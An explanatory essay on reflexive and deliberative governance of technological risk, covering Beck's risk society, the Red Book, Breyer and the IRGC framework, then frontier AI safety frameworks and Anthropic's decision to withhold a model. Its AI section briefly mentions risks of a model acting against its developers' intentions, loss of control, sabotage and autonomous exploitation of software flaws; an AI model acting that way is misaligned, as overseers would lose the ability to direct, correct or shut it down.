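# Reflexive and deliberative governance of technological risk, including advanced AI

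## Technological risk and the idea of reflexive governance

Technological risk is the possibility that a technology will harm people or the things they depend on. Governments and companies mostly deal with it through technocratic risk management: experts identify hazards, estimate how probable and how severe each one is, and choose controls that keep the risk below a set limit. In reflexive governance, the people who govern a technology also examine and revise their own assumptions and aims, and look at the side effects of what they do. In *Reflexive governance*, Feindt and Weiland trace the term to scattered academic uses in the 1990s. Environmental policy researchers took it up in the following decade, disappointed that regulation and market incentives had not brought a large and lasting fall in pollution. Deliberative methods, such as citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lottery,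 let people outside the expert bodies take part in this examination.

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that it would not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, a decision that shows what these approaches have to deal with. The model is an example of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, help with research and carry out long tasks on a computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in tests the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That skill is equally useful for repairing software and for attacking it. Anthropic offered the model only to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, and restricted them to using it for cybersecurity work.

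Deciding whether to release such a model means asking how likely harm is, how bad it would be, what the model is for, and who may make that choice.

Specialists can make progress in estimating likelihood and severity. Anthropic judged the risk that one of its models would help someone produce known chemical or biological weapons to be very low but not negligible. For novel weapons, it judged the risk to be low even if the model were generally released, though with substantial uncertainty. It judged the risk of the model itself acting against its developers' intentions to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. More testing could make all of these estimates more precise.

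However, no test could settle whether the model should go to the defenders of software first, to every paying customer, or to nobody yet. That depends on how one weighs the interests of people who would lose a useful tool against those of people whose systems might be attacked. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model and Anthropic considered their results, but the company made the decision. Its published policy on catastrophic risk did not require it to hold the model back. Two months later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a weaker model. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported the launch as a reversal of sorts, since the company had at first thought such a model too dangerous for the public. Both decisions may have been good, but Anthropic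 made them itself.

### Beck's argument

Concern that the people who create a hazard also judge its risks predates AI. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck gave the best-known statement of it in *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), published in English as *Risk Society* (1992). The German edition sold about 60,000 copies in five years, which is rare for a work of social science.

In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of his book, Beck (1986) argued that modern industry produces hazards in the same process that produces wealth. People put up with the hazards while they are short of food and shelter. Once scarcity eases and the hazards pile up, politics begins to turn on who bears the harms as well as who gets the goods. Beck had in mind above all radioactivity and the toxins in air, water and food. He contrasted these with older dangers that anyone could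 notice, such as the fumes from the Thames in the early nineteenth century, which reportedly choked sailors who fell in before they could drown. A mother cannot smell pesticide residue in her breast milk, so she depends on chemists' instruments to detect it and on their theories to understand what it means.

The people who bear the hazard therefore depend on experts. Beck's main charge was that science, industry and the state created the hazards and also decide how large they are and how much of them is acceptable. He accused experts less of lying than of making choices in their calculations that they do not present as choices. He cited a 1985 report in which the German government's council of environmental experts found that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous "on average". An average can conceal a group for whom the dose is dangerous, and the council conceded in the next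 sentence that children living near industrial emitters sometimes had dangerous concentrations. Assessors also tended to consider pollutants one at a time, though people breathe, drink and eat them together. Studies of reactor safety estimated the probability of accidents that engineers could quantify, but left out the spread of nuclear weapons and the length of the commitment to future generations. "There is no expert on risk," Beck concluded, because any line between acceptable and unacceptable exposure rests partly on a view of how people wish to live.

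The last part of the argument concerns responsibility. Suppose farm chemicals have contaminated the soil. The farmer spread them, but European agricultural rules had pushed farmers towards intensive production. The manufacturer sold a legal product. The authorities licensed it with the support of scientists, who did not apply it themselves. Because all of them contributed to the contamination, nobody has to answer for the whole. Beck's later essay *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* calls this "organized irresponsibility". The term applies even when everyone involved performs their duties, because none of those duties covers the joint result.

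Beck's 2006 lecture *Living in the world risk society* described how people come to suspect that the institutions they trusted to control danger are sources of it. He also addressed the obvious objection that people in rich countries live more safely than almost anyone before them. He replied that a risk is the anticipation of a catastrophe, so a society that anticipates disasters has to act on them whether or not it is objectively safer. This explains why safe societies quarrel so much about danger. It does little to show that expert control fails, and a defender of expert control can fairly point to the accidents and diseases it has reduced. In the preface to his book, Beck acknowledged that it contained social theory "without any methodological safeguards". His theory is better read as a diagnosis to check case by case than as an established finding.

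The Mythos decision partly fits Beck's diagnosis, because one company built the model, assessed it and chose who could have access to it. But it was clear who was responsible, since the company made the decision openly and gave reasons. Responsibility would be harder to assign if someone used a released model in an attack, because people could blame the attacker, the developer, the firm that sold the flawed software or the bodies that tested the model beforehand.

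The most persistent criticism of Beck concerns class. He wrote of a "boomerang effect", in which the hazards of industry eventually harm the people who profit from it, so that even the rich and powerful are not safe. Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, took him to mean that an egalitarian distribution of risks would replace the hierarchy of class, and argued that it does not. People with money can afford to live where exposure is low, while others have little choice but to live where it is high. Mythen, in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, had already questioned whether the harms fall on everybody.

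Beck replied that Curran had looked only at risks to individuals and their life chances. He argued that systemic risks, which involve the state, science, corporations and the law together, follow a different logic, and that class was too weak a category to capture it. Curran answered in *What is a critical theory of the risk society?* (2013) by arguing for the importance of inequalities of wealth and power. Beck had never denied such inequalities altogether. In the 1986 chapter he accepted that exposure partly follows class, and in the 2006 lecture he stated as a first law that "catastrophic risk follows the poor".

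Curran seems right about the distribution of harm. *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis* (Curran, 2018) observes that Beck's stronger claims about class greatly influenced the field but never won wide acceptance. Beck's reply still holds for the rest of his theory, because his argument about self-assessment and scattered responsibility doesn't require harms to fall equally. If anything, Curran's point strengthens that argument, since decision-makers who can move away from a hazard have less reason to be careful with it.

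### Two meanings of "reflexive"

Beck called the condition he described "reflexive modernisation". He used "reflexive" mainly to mean something like "rebounding", in that modern society has to face the consequences of its own success, whether or not anyone has reflected on them. The word has caused confusion because it sounds as though it means "thoughtful".

Voß, Kemp and Bauknecht (2006), in *Reflexive governance*, distinguished two senses of reflexivity. In first-order reflexivity, a society unintentionally comes up against the side effects of its own actions. In second-order reflexivity, people recognise this condition and deliberately change their institutions and ways of handling problems to cope with it.

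CFCs illustrate the difference between first-order and second-order reflexivity. Chemists developed them as refrigerants, and Beck recalled that some forty-five years passed before two other chemists, Rowland and Molina, proposed in 1974 that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. A society confronted with such a side effect is reflexive in the first-order sense, and it remains so if it only bans the substance. Second-order reflexivity would mean also asking why nobody had been obliged to look for effects in the upper atmosphere, and then changing how new chemicals reach the market. Voß and colleagues argue that even environmental protection can be first-order, when the people who carry it out repair damage without asking how their own approach to problems helped to cause it.

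Some writers would drop the first-order sense. Voß and colleagues report that Andy Stirling, a scholar of technology policy, reserves the word "reflexive" for intentionally recognizing that an appraisal depends on the perspectives and commitments of those who make it. This narrower usage has some merit because it matches what most people would expect the word to mean. The wider usage draws attention to a gap that matters in practice, since side effects can rebound on an institution for decades without the institution learning anything about itself.

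The evidence suggests that reflexivity in practice often falls well short of the theory. *A reflexive look at reflexivity in environmental sociology*, a 2016 review, cites several empirical studies in which scientific experts rarely questioned their own assumptions, and it warns against supposing that science has become reflexive just because theorists expected it to. Experts may also study their audience closely to protect their authority, presenting results as certain and keeping their doubts private. This takes considerable self-awareness, but it doesn't open their claims to challenge. Members of the public who have lost their old certainties may retreat into nationalism or fundamentalism instead of examining their assumptions.

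The Mythos release contains some second-order elements. Anthropic discussed problems it had found in its own safety processes after staff began using the model, and for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review before allowing wide internal use of an early version. These are real changes of practice in response to a new hazard, but the company chose them itself, and people outside it had no formal way to ask for different ones.

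### Technocratic, participatory and deliberative decisions

A decision is technocratic when experts define the problem, assess it by their own methods and choose or effectively determine the answer. In their introduction to the English edition of Beck's book, Scott Lash and Brian Wynne describe an example. British farm workers said that herbicides were damaging their health, and the government referred the matter to its Pesticides Advisory Committee, most of whose members were toxicologists. The committee reviewed the laboratory literature and found no risk. The workers returned with a larger dossier of medical cases, which the committee dismissed as anecdote. After further public pressure, the committee reviewed the matter again and concluded that there was no risk provided that manufacturers produced the herbicide correctly and workers used it correctly.

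The farm workers knew more than the committee about how the herbicides were used. Instructions went missing or became illegible, proper spraying equipment was often unavailable, protective clothing was poor, and crews sprayed in the wrong weather because the job had to get done. The toxicology may have been sound, but the committee wrongly assumed that the herbicides would be used correctly. Toxicologists were badly placed to check this assumption and had treated it as outside their responsibility. Lash and Wynne do not show that the herbicides caused the illnesses, and a collection of cases without a comparison group could not have shown it.

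A decision is participatory when people outside the expert bodies take part in it, whether by supplying evidence, helping to set the question or sharing in the choice. If the farm workers had sat on the committee, or testified to it on equal terms about how spraying really happens, its procedure would have been participatory to that extent. Participation doesn't guarantee good discussion, since millions of people can vote in a referendum without having heard the other side's best argument.

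A deliberative decision comes from reasoned discussion among people who have heard evidence and opposing views before they judge. A closed panel of toxicologists that carefully debates a question is deliberating, even though the process is not participatory.

The three terms describe different features of a decision, so one procedure can have all of them. For the herbicide, toxicologists could estimate the harm at a given dose, and farm workers could establish what doses people receive. A panel of citizens who had questioned both groups could then recommend how much remaining risk is worth accepting for the sake of the crop, and a minister could decide and give reasons. The toxicologists would still answer the scientific questions, but they would no longer settle by default how much harm is acceptable, which their science cannot determine.

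Deliberation is easily confused with two cheaper ways of hearing from the public. If a government wanted to know whether a company should release a model like Mythos Preview, it could run an opinion poll of perhaps a thousand people. A good sample would give a fair picture of what the population thinks now, including the many who have never considered the matter. But each person answers alone, so the poll cannot show what they would think after an hour's discussion with someone who disagrees.

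In a consultation, the government would publish a proposal and invite comments, and some replies would probably contain facts that officials had missed. But respondents select themselves, which favours organisations with staff to write submissions, and none of them has to answer anyone else's points. The government also keeps control of both the question and the decision.

In a deliberative forum, a smaller group might hear from a security researcher who expects a wave of attacks and a hospital's software manager who wants to use the model to find flaws before attackers do. The members would question both, argue among themselves and perhaps change their minds. The process is slow and reaches few people, and whoever picks the witnesses has considerable influence over the outcome. But it is the only one of these methods that requires participants to weigh the competing considerations together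 before they answer.

Real discussions seldom come close to the ideal, since people have their own interests and argue to win. Voß and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for purely rational discourse are not widespread, but they contend that people can learn from one another without them, because anyone who needs public acceptance or a political decision has to adjust their position to meet relevant objections. For this to work, the process has to be open to diverse perspectives and let people present them as equals. The farm workers had a relevant objection from the beginning, but the committee was able to ignore it until the public protested.

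## How technocratic risk management works

The committee that reviewed the farm workers' herbicide carried out one part of a procedure that regulators apply, with variations, to chemicals, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Experts estimate a risk and compare it with a risk tolerance, the most risk the decision-maker will accept. If the risk exceeds the tolerance, they choose controls and then monitor whether the controls work. AI companies follow a similar sequence in the safety frameworks they publish for their most capable models.

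### From hazard to control

To assess the risk from a chemical, experts first ask whether it causes a particular illness. They then estimate how the chance of illness rises with the dose, and how large a dose people receive. A mistake in either estimate would make the final risk figure wrong, which is why it mattered that the herbicide committee had assumed that people would use the herbicide correctly.

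Accident rates are easier to estimate when accidents happen often enough to count. For rare events, assessors write scenarios and rely on expert judgement, and they never have enough evidence for an exact probability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk Assessment and Regulation in the Federal Government*. Engineers often break a rare accident down into more common failures. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of losing all power is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. A flood that could reach both generators would make the true figure higher, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how completely the engineers have listed what can go wrong.

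The usual way to combine probability and severity is to calculate the expected loss:

**Expected loss = Σ (probability of an outcome × severity of that outcome)**

The symbol Σ means that the assessor adds up the products for all the outcomes. Suppose a country's airlines face two kinds of cabin fire, and the regulator is considering a rule that would require slower-burning seats. Fires would be as frequent as before, but more passengers would escape. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

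| Outcome | Chance per year | Deaths with old seats | Deaths with new seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller fire | 0.10 | 50 | 32 |
| Larger fire | 0.02 | 150 | 90 |
| Expected deaths per year | | 8 | 5 |

With the old seats, the expected loss is (0.10 × 50) + (0.02 × 150) = 8 deaths a year. The new seats reduce it to 5, so the rule prevents 3 deaths a year on average.

The regulator might also have a tolerance of at most a 1-in-100 chance each year of a fire that kills 100 people or more. With the old seats, the chance is 1 in 50, which is too high. The new seats meet the limit because they reduce deaths in the larger fire to 90. This limit is useful because the formula gives a 1-in-50 chance of 150 deaths the same weight as three certain deaths every year, and many people think a single large disaster is worse.

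To compare a rule's benefits with its cost, the regulator needs a dollar value for the deaths the rule prevents. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $2 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies that used explicit figures had converged on about $1–2 million by the late 1980s, according to a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988).

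At $2 million per life, the new seats prevent a loss of $6 million a year. If they cost $300,000 a year, or $100,000 for each life saved, the rule easily passes. If they cost $9 million a year, or $3 million per life, it fails. But the same study found that staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used values as high as $7 million per life. At that value, even the $9 million seats would pass, although the fire risk is the same.

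Monitoring is the last step, and regulators can easily neglect it. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss-based body, gives the example of North Sea herring (IRGC, 2017). The stock collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored signs that it was very low, and the fishery had to close. When similar signs appeared in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. IRGC attributes the success partly to better knowledge of the fish and partly to the involvement of the fishermen, who had to accept short-term losses.

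### Facts, values and the Red Book

By the early 1980s, US regulators' decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances had come under attack, and Congress wanted the science behind such decisions to be more reliable and objective. It provided for the study that became the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. The committee defined risk assessment as using factual evidence to establish how exposure to a hazard affects health. Risk management was deciding what to do about the risk, a decision in which regulators also weigh engineering, economic, social and political concerns.

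The committee acknowledged that assessors have to make policy choices where the evidence is inconclusive, although people often summarise its position as a separation of facts from values. For example, they may know how many rats develop tumours at high doses and need to estimate how many people will at low ones. Several mathematical curves may fit the rat data but diverge at low doses, so assessors have to choose one. The choice can greatly change the estimated risk. If cancer risk was assumed to rise in proportion to dose, existing data indicated that one form of dioxin was among the most carcinogenic chemicals known, but under another assumption the same data suggested it was much less dangerous.

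The committee recommended that agencies settle such choices in advance, in written guidelines, and allow exceptions where specific evidence justified them. Assessors could then no longer pick whichever curve gave the answer a minister or manufacturer wanted. The National Research Council's *Sustainability and the U.S. EPA* (2011) notes that a 2009 review still endorsed clear default assumptions of this kind.

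Some critics, including an industry group, wanted to move risk assessment into a separate scientific body. The committee decided against it because the move would not fix the main problem, a lack of data, and would make assessors slower to meet regulators' needs. It asked instead for a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management, with written assessments that explained their assumptions and outside scientists to review the important ones. Ten years later one of its members, Warner North, suggested that practice may have gone too far in separating the two. In the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), he stressed that the committee had advocated distinguishing them and had wanted communication in both directions.

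The Red Book still left experts to complete their analysis and then summarise it for whoever had to decide. A later committee rejected this arrangement in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) because an accurate summary can still answer the wrong question. For example, the US government had spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive waste might leak from a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Many technical experts came to regard the site as potentially acceptable, but most Nevadans did not. They asked why a state that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear test site should take the waste as well. The government also had not made a convincing case that it needed a permanent repository soon, since its own regulator considered surface storage safe for decades. Better estimates of leakage would not have answered either objection.

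The 1996 committee proposed that analysis and deliberation should alternate from the start. It defined analysis as experts' use of rigorous methods to answer factual questions, and deliberation as the discussion through which people raise issues, understand them and make decisions, including what to analyse next. Experts also deliberate when they review one another's work, but the committee wanted the people affected to take part.

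A negotiation over drinking water in 1992 and 1993 shows how this can work. Chlorine kills microbes but leaves by-products that may be harmful, and the EPA feared that any limit it set on these by-products would fail in court for lack of data. It invited the interested parties to negotiate a rule, with a technical committee to analyse the risks. In their discussions, the negotiators soon discovered that they knew too little about the quality of untreated water in different regions. They agreed on a provisional limit, a requirement for large water suppliers to collect the missing data for analysis, and a date for reconsidering the limit.

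The committee also explained why analysis could never be enough. No calculation can determine whether a 30 per cent lifetime cancer risk to one person is better or worse than a 15 per cent risk to two people. The expected-loss formula treats the two as equal, at 0.3 cancers, because it adds up risks without regard to who bears them. Someone who cares about fairness might reasonably prefer to spread the risk.

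The National Academies gave three reasons for broad participation: governments need the consent of the governed, non-specialists know things that experts miss, and people may accept a decision more readily if they had a part in it. The cases the committee described give the most support to the second reason. For example, when AIDS activists and doctors pressed the Food and Drug Administration to test drugs faster, the agency came to see that some assumptions behind its caution did not necessarily apply to AIDS drugs. The evidence that participation builds trust is weaker, and the committee said only that participation "may" help. The committee chose its cases as illustrations and did not compare them with similar decisions that experts had made alone.

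### The case for insulated experts

Three years earlier, Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and soon to join the US Supreme Court, had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of dispute. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he argued that risk regulation worked badly because experts faced too much political pressure and had too little authority.

Breyer called it "tunnel vision" when regulators pursue the last traces of one hazard and overlook what else the money could do. Zubler (1994), reviewing Breyer's book, retells its example of a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was already clean enough for children to eat its dirt on 70 days a year without harm. Another $9.3 million raised this to 245 days, although the site was a swamp where no children ate dirt, and more than half of the volatile chemicals would have evaporated by 2000 anyway.

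He also complained that publicity largely determined which hazards received attention. In 1990 the EPA's scientific advisers compared the public's ranking of risks with that of experts. The public ranked industrial pollution of waterways high and worried little about radon, an invisible radioactive gas, while the experts did the reverse. Agencies also failed to check the effects of their own rules. One set of sewage rules would have saved one life every five years but caused two extra cancer deaths every year by encouraging operators to burn the waste, an expected ten deaths for each life saved.

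Breyer thought these failures reinforced one another. In his account, people misjudge small risks, though other writers dispute this, and Congress responds to their alarm with strict and inconsistent laws. Scientists cannot give firm answers about low doses, so interest groups can plausibly say that any standard is too weak. If the laws don't reassure people, people demand stricter ones.

Breyer proposed a small central group of civil servants with experience in several agencies, and hoped it would gradually build confidence in regulation. Its members would set priorities across the government, move money to where it saved the most lives, and have enough protection from politics to resist public panic and lobbying. At Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had already answered the charge in his book, arguing that a single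 group that publishes its criteria turns many obscure decisions into a few policy choices that Congress and the public can see and change.

Aviation provides some of the best evidence for his side. A Federal Aviation Administration rule on cabin fires cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while an EPA rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion per life, or 42,000 times as much. Cabin fires don't kill enough people for the waste money to have saved 42,000 airline passengers, but it is difficult to think of a consistent set of values that would justify both figures. Despite its interest in participation, the 1996 committee observed that airline safety had improved fairly continuously over long periods, and that the public trusted the responsible institutions although few people understood the technology.

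Larger comparisons seemed to support Breyer too. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. In a follow-up study, Tengs and John Graham calculated that the United States could save another 60,200 lives a year by redirecting the same money to more cost-effective measures.

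Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found a serious flaw in that calculation. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study, 79 had never taken effect, often because the EPA had rejected them or never proposed them, so there was no spending on them to redirect. Tengs replied that, according to experts interviewed for the research, some firms might have adopted such measures without a rule, but Heinzerling thought it implausible that firms would volunteer for such expensive controls. The studies also left out benefits other than lives saved, such as less illness or healthier ecosystems.

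The country was probably neglecting cheap ways to save lives, but the study is poor evidence that environmental regulators were wasting vast sums. More than half of the lives saved in its calculation came from medicine, and less than 2 per cent of the gain came from moving money within the EPA.

The episode is also relevant to Breyer's remedy, a new group modeled on the White House office that reviews regulations. Graham became head of that office in 2001. Heinzerling, who had testified to the Senate about his nomination, accused him of using his data to serve an anti-regulatory agenda. Breyer wanted career civil servants rather than political appointees to staff his group, which might have avoided this quarrel. But a central group with authority over every agency would spread its mistakes further than any single agency could.

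### When the assumptions hold

The procedure assumes that experts can list the possible harms. This is reasonable for a mature technology used in familiar ways, since past accidents have revealed most of what can go wrong. It is less reasonable when a project is new or people disagree about what counts as harm. At a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, assessors at first omitted the risks of transporting waste and of starting up and shutting down the plant. They added these later, but never addressed the residents' worry that an incinerator might encourage industry to produce more waste.

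Experts also have to be able to estimate probabilities. They can do this with some confidence when there are many similar cases and conditions stay much the same, as with commercial flights. They can sometimes do it without a long accident record if they understand the parts of a system well and test them separately. But the Red Book committee noted that agencies had to evaluate hundreds of chemicals for which they had no data on human risk. An estimate for such a chemical depends heavily on default assumptions, and at some point giving a number may lead people to think experts know more than they do.

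Settling values beforehand works best when nearly everyone wants the same outcome. Passengers, airlines and regulators all want aircraft not to crash, so they can leave the details to engineers. A legislature can also settle a disagreement in advance by passing a clear standard, which experts can then apply to thousands of routine permits. This approach fails when the assessment reveals a conflict that nobody had settled, such as whether a town with several polluting plants should accept another.

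The last assumption is that experts are disinterested. This is most plausible when their pay and reputation don't depend on the answer and rivals can check their work, which is why the Red Book committee wanted written assessments and outside review. A company that assesses its own product has an interest in the result, however careful its staff are. Even honest experts may favour one side through their methods. The 1996 committee pointed out that the standard statistical practice of presuming no effect until there is evidence of one puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict an activity.

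### Matching participation to the problem

If these assumptions hold for some risks and fail for others, neither Breyer's central group nor a public forum will suit every case. In 2005, IRGC published an intermediate framework developed by the German sociologist Ortwin Renn. Business, government and academic leaders had helped to create IRGC in 2003. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025), in *The International Risk Governance Council*, recall that its founders thought many risks needed broader governance because nobody could simply "manage" or "control" them. IRGC struggled to find additional funding and closed after 2023.

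The framework adds a stage before the usual procedure, in which experts and stakeholders agree on what the problem is and where its boundaries lie. Experts then assess the risk as usual, while social scientists carry out what IRGC calls a concern assessment, a study of what different groups believe and fear about the risk. Decision-makers use both assessments to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and then choose, carry out and monitor the controls. IRGC favours clearly separating the responsibilities of those who assess the risk and those who manage it, but wants both groups involved in defining the problem and judging acceptability.

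How many people should take part depends on what makes the risk difficult. *(Re)Conceptualizing decision-making tools in a risk governance framework for emerging technologies* lists IRGC's kinds of risk alongside forms of discussion that range from "instrumental" to "participative". Renn and the risk scientist Terje Aven also described strategies for coping with risk, which *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* summarises. Put together, the scheme looks roughly like this, with Yucca Mountain added as an example of the last kind:

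| Kind of risk | Source of difficulty | Example | Approach | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Little dispute about causes or remedies | Car and plane accidents | Routine regulation | Agency staff |
| Complex | Many interacting causes | Failure of an electricity grid | More expert research | Outside scientists as well |
| Uncertain | Scarce or poor data | Release of a new organism | Precaution | Affected groups as well |
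| Ambiguous | Conflicting values or readings of the evidence | Yucca Mountain | Discussion of the differences | The wider public as well |

The scheme is more practical than a general call for participation because it reserves slow, expensive methods for the disputes that need them. For example, a regulator can require seat belts without convening a citizens' assembly. The 1996 committee reached a similar view and compared choosing a process to a doctor's diagnosis.

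Much then depends on who classifies the risk. Most real risks combine several of these difficulties, and they can change over time. An agency that prefers to work alone has a reason to call a risk simple or complex, and the people it leaves out may be the ones who could show that it is neither. The herbicide committee regarded the laboratory evidence as clear, so it could easily have classified its problem as a matter for toxicologists. IRGC's best safeguard is to involve stakeholders before anyone has classified the problem. In the herbicide case, that would have meant asking the farm workers how they sprayed before deciding which experts to consult.

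## Who sets the risk limits for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers mostly set their own risk limits, whereas in aviation and nuclear power a public regulator sets them. The developers do this in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they identify, measure and limit catastrophic risk from their models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. California and the European Union have since made frameworks part of their law but left most of the limits to the companies.

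### How a framework works

A company first chooses which risks its safety framework will cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by the non-profit SaferAI, compares all twelve frameworks and reports that most cover two to four kinds of risk. These are usually help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. For each risk, the company sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the danger became serious. The company then tests its models, and if one reaches a threshold, it adds safeguards and decides whether to proceed.

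Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows the sequence for biological and chemical weapons. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic puts such models behind classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, and pays outsiders who find ways around them. It also protects the models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Its specialists write an assessment of the remaining risk, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

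Test results rarely settle whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. Better tools or prompting may also reveal abilities that the tests missed. OpenAI therefore relies on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was below it. Anthropic (2026) reported a similar problem in February with its threshold for automating AI research. Ruling out that a model had reached this threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like", so the company also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

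People inside the companies make nearly all of the choices. The examples in this table come mainly from the twelve frameworks as they stood in 2025:

| Choice | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to cover | The company | Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because it considers the research immature |
| Where to put a threshold | The company | Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario |
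| How to test a model | Company staff, sometimes with outside testers | No company promised to let outside testers report without interference |
| Which safeguards are enough | The company | OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation |
| Whether to proceed | Senior executives | OpenAI's leaders decide whether to accept the remaining risk, though a committee of the board can reverse them |

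It makes sense for the companies to do much of this work, because they know their models best and can change a test within days when a new model makes it useless. But that knowledge doesn't qualify them to say how much danger other people should accept.

### How the frameworks scored

SaferAI's study, first published in December 2025, is the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Two researchers did the scoring and two others checked it for consistency. A framework scored zero on a criterion if it left out the practice entirely, and vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

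Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent and a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its competitors' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. It would have scored 75 per cent on governance, compared with a median of 20 per cent, because practices such as risk committees and outside audits already existed at some companies. It would have scored only 39 per cent on risk analysis, where the companies had little to copy from one another.

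Most companies scored below 10 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, and the highest, Meta, scored 22 per cent. No framework stated a risk tolerance as a probability of a given severity of harm. Nearly every company also scored zero for seeking outside guidance, including from the public, on what its tolerance should be. Google DeepMind received 10 per cent for saying that it drew on "relevant high-quality research" and industry forums. But ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Most had therefore described a decision procedure without saying what level of risk should lead them to refuse development or release.

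Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not their practice. A careful company would score badly if its document was short, and a company could score well without keeping its promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the report on its tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing the results.

The rankings also depend heavily on the choice of criteria. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, placed Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. SaferAI's criteria come from an earlier proposal, based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, that several of the same researchers helped to write. A low score therefore partly reflects how far a company departs from SaferAI's own view of good risk management. The study also discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company that came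 third, to write its framework. The finding about tolerances is more reliable, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

At least three of the companies have changed their documents since SaferAI scored them. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, reports that the company now starts assessing and reducing some risks at a lower level of capability and promises stronger security against misuse. OpenAI kept its existing framework and added the one it published in May.

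Anthropic made the largest change. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors continued. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

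This argument has some force, and Anthropic published its reasons. SaferAI found that other companies had not always done so when they weakened a commitment. But the amount of risk Anthropic will accept now depends partly on its rivals. The company added some outside checks in return. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, can demand an external review of the company's risk reports and has to approve the reviewers, who may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential information. However, neither Anthropic's new policy nor OpenAI's new section on acceptable risk gives a probability of catastrophe that the company would refuse to exceed.

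### Why a severity threshold is not a tolerance

Several frameworks contain numbers, which can make the limits look firmer than they are. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figure for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion of damage. These severity thresholds identify the disasters that each company wants to prevent, but not the probability of such a disaster that it will accept.

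Suppose a company undertakes to guard against events that would kill 1,000 people. If its model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing such an event each year, the expected loss is:

**1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 deaths a year**

If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is:

**1,000 × 1/100 = 10 deaths a year**

The second model is a hundred times as dangerous, yet the severity threshold is the same for both. A risk tolerance would distinguish between them. For example, it might require that the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people be at most 1 in 10,000. The first model would just meet this limit and the second would exceed it.

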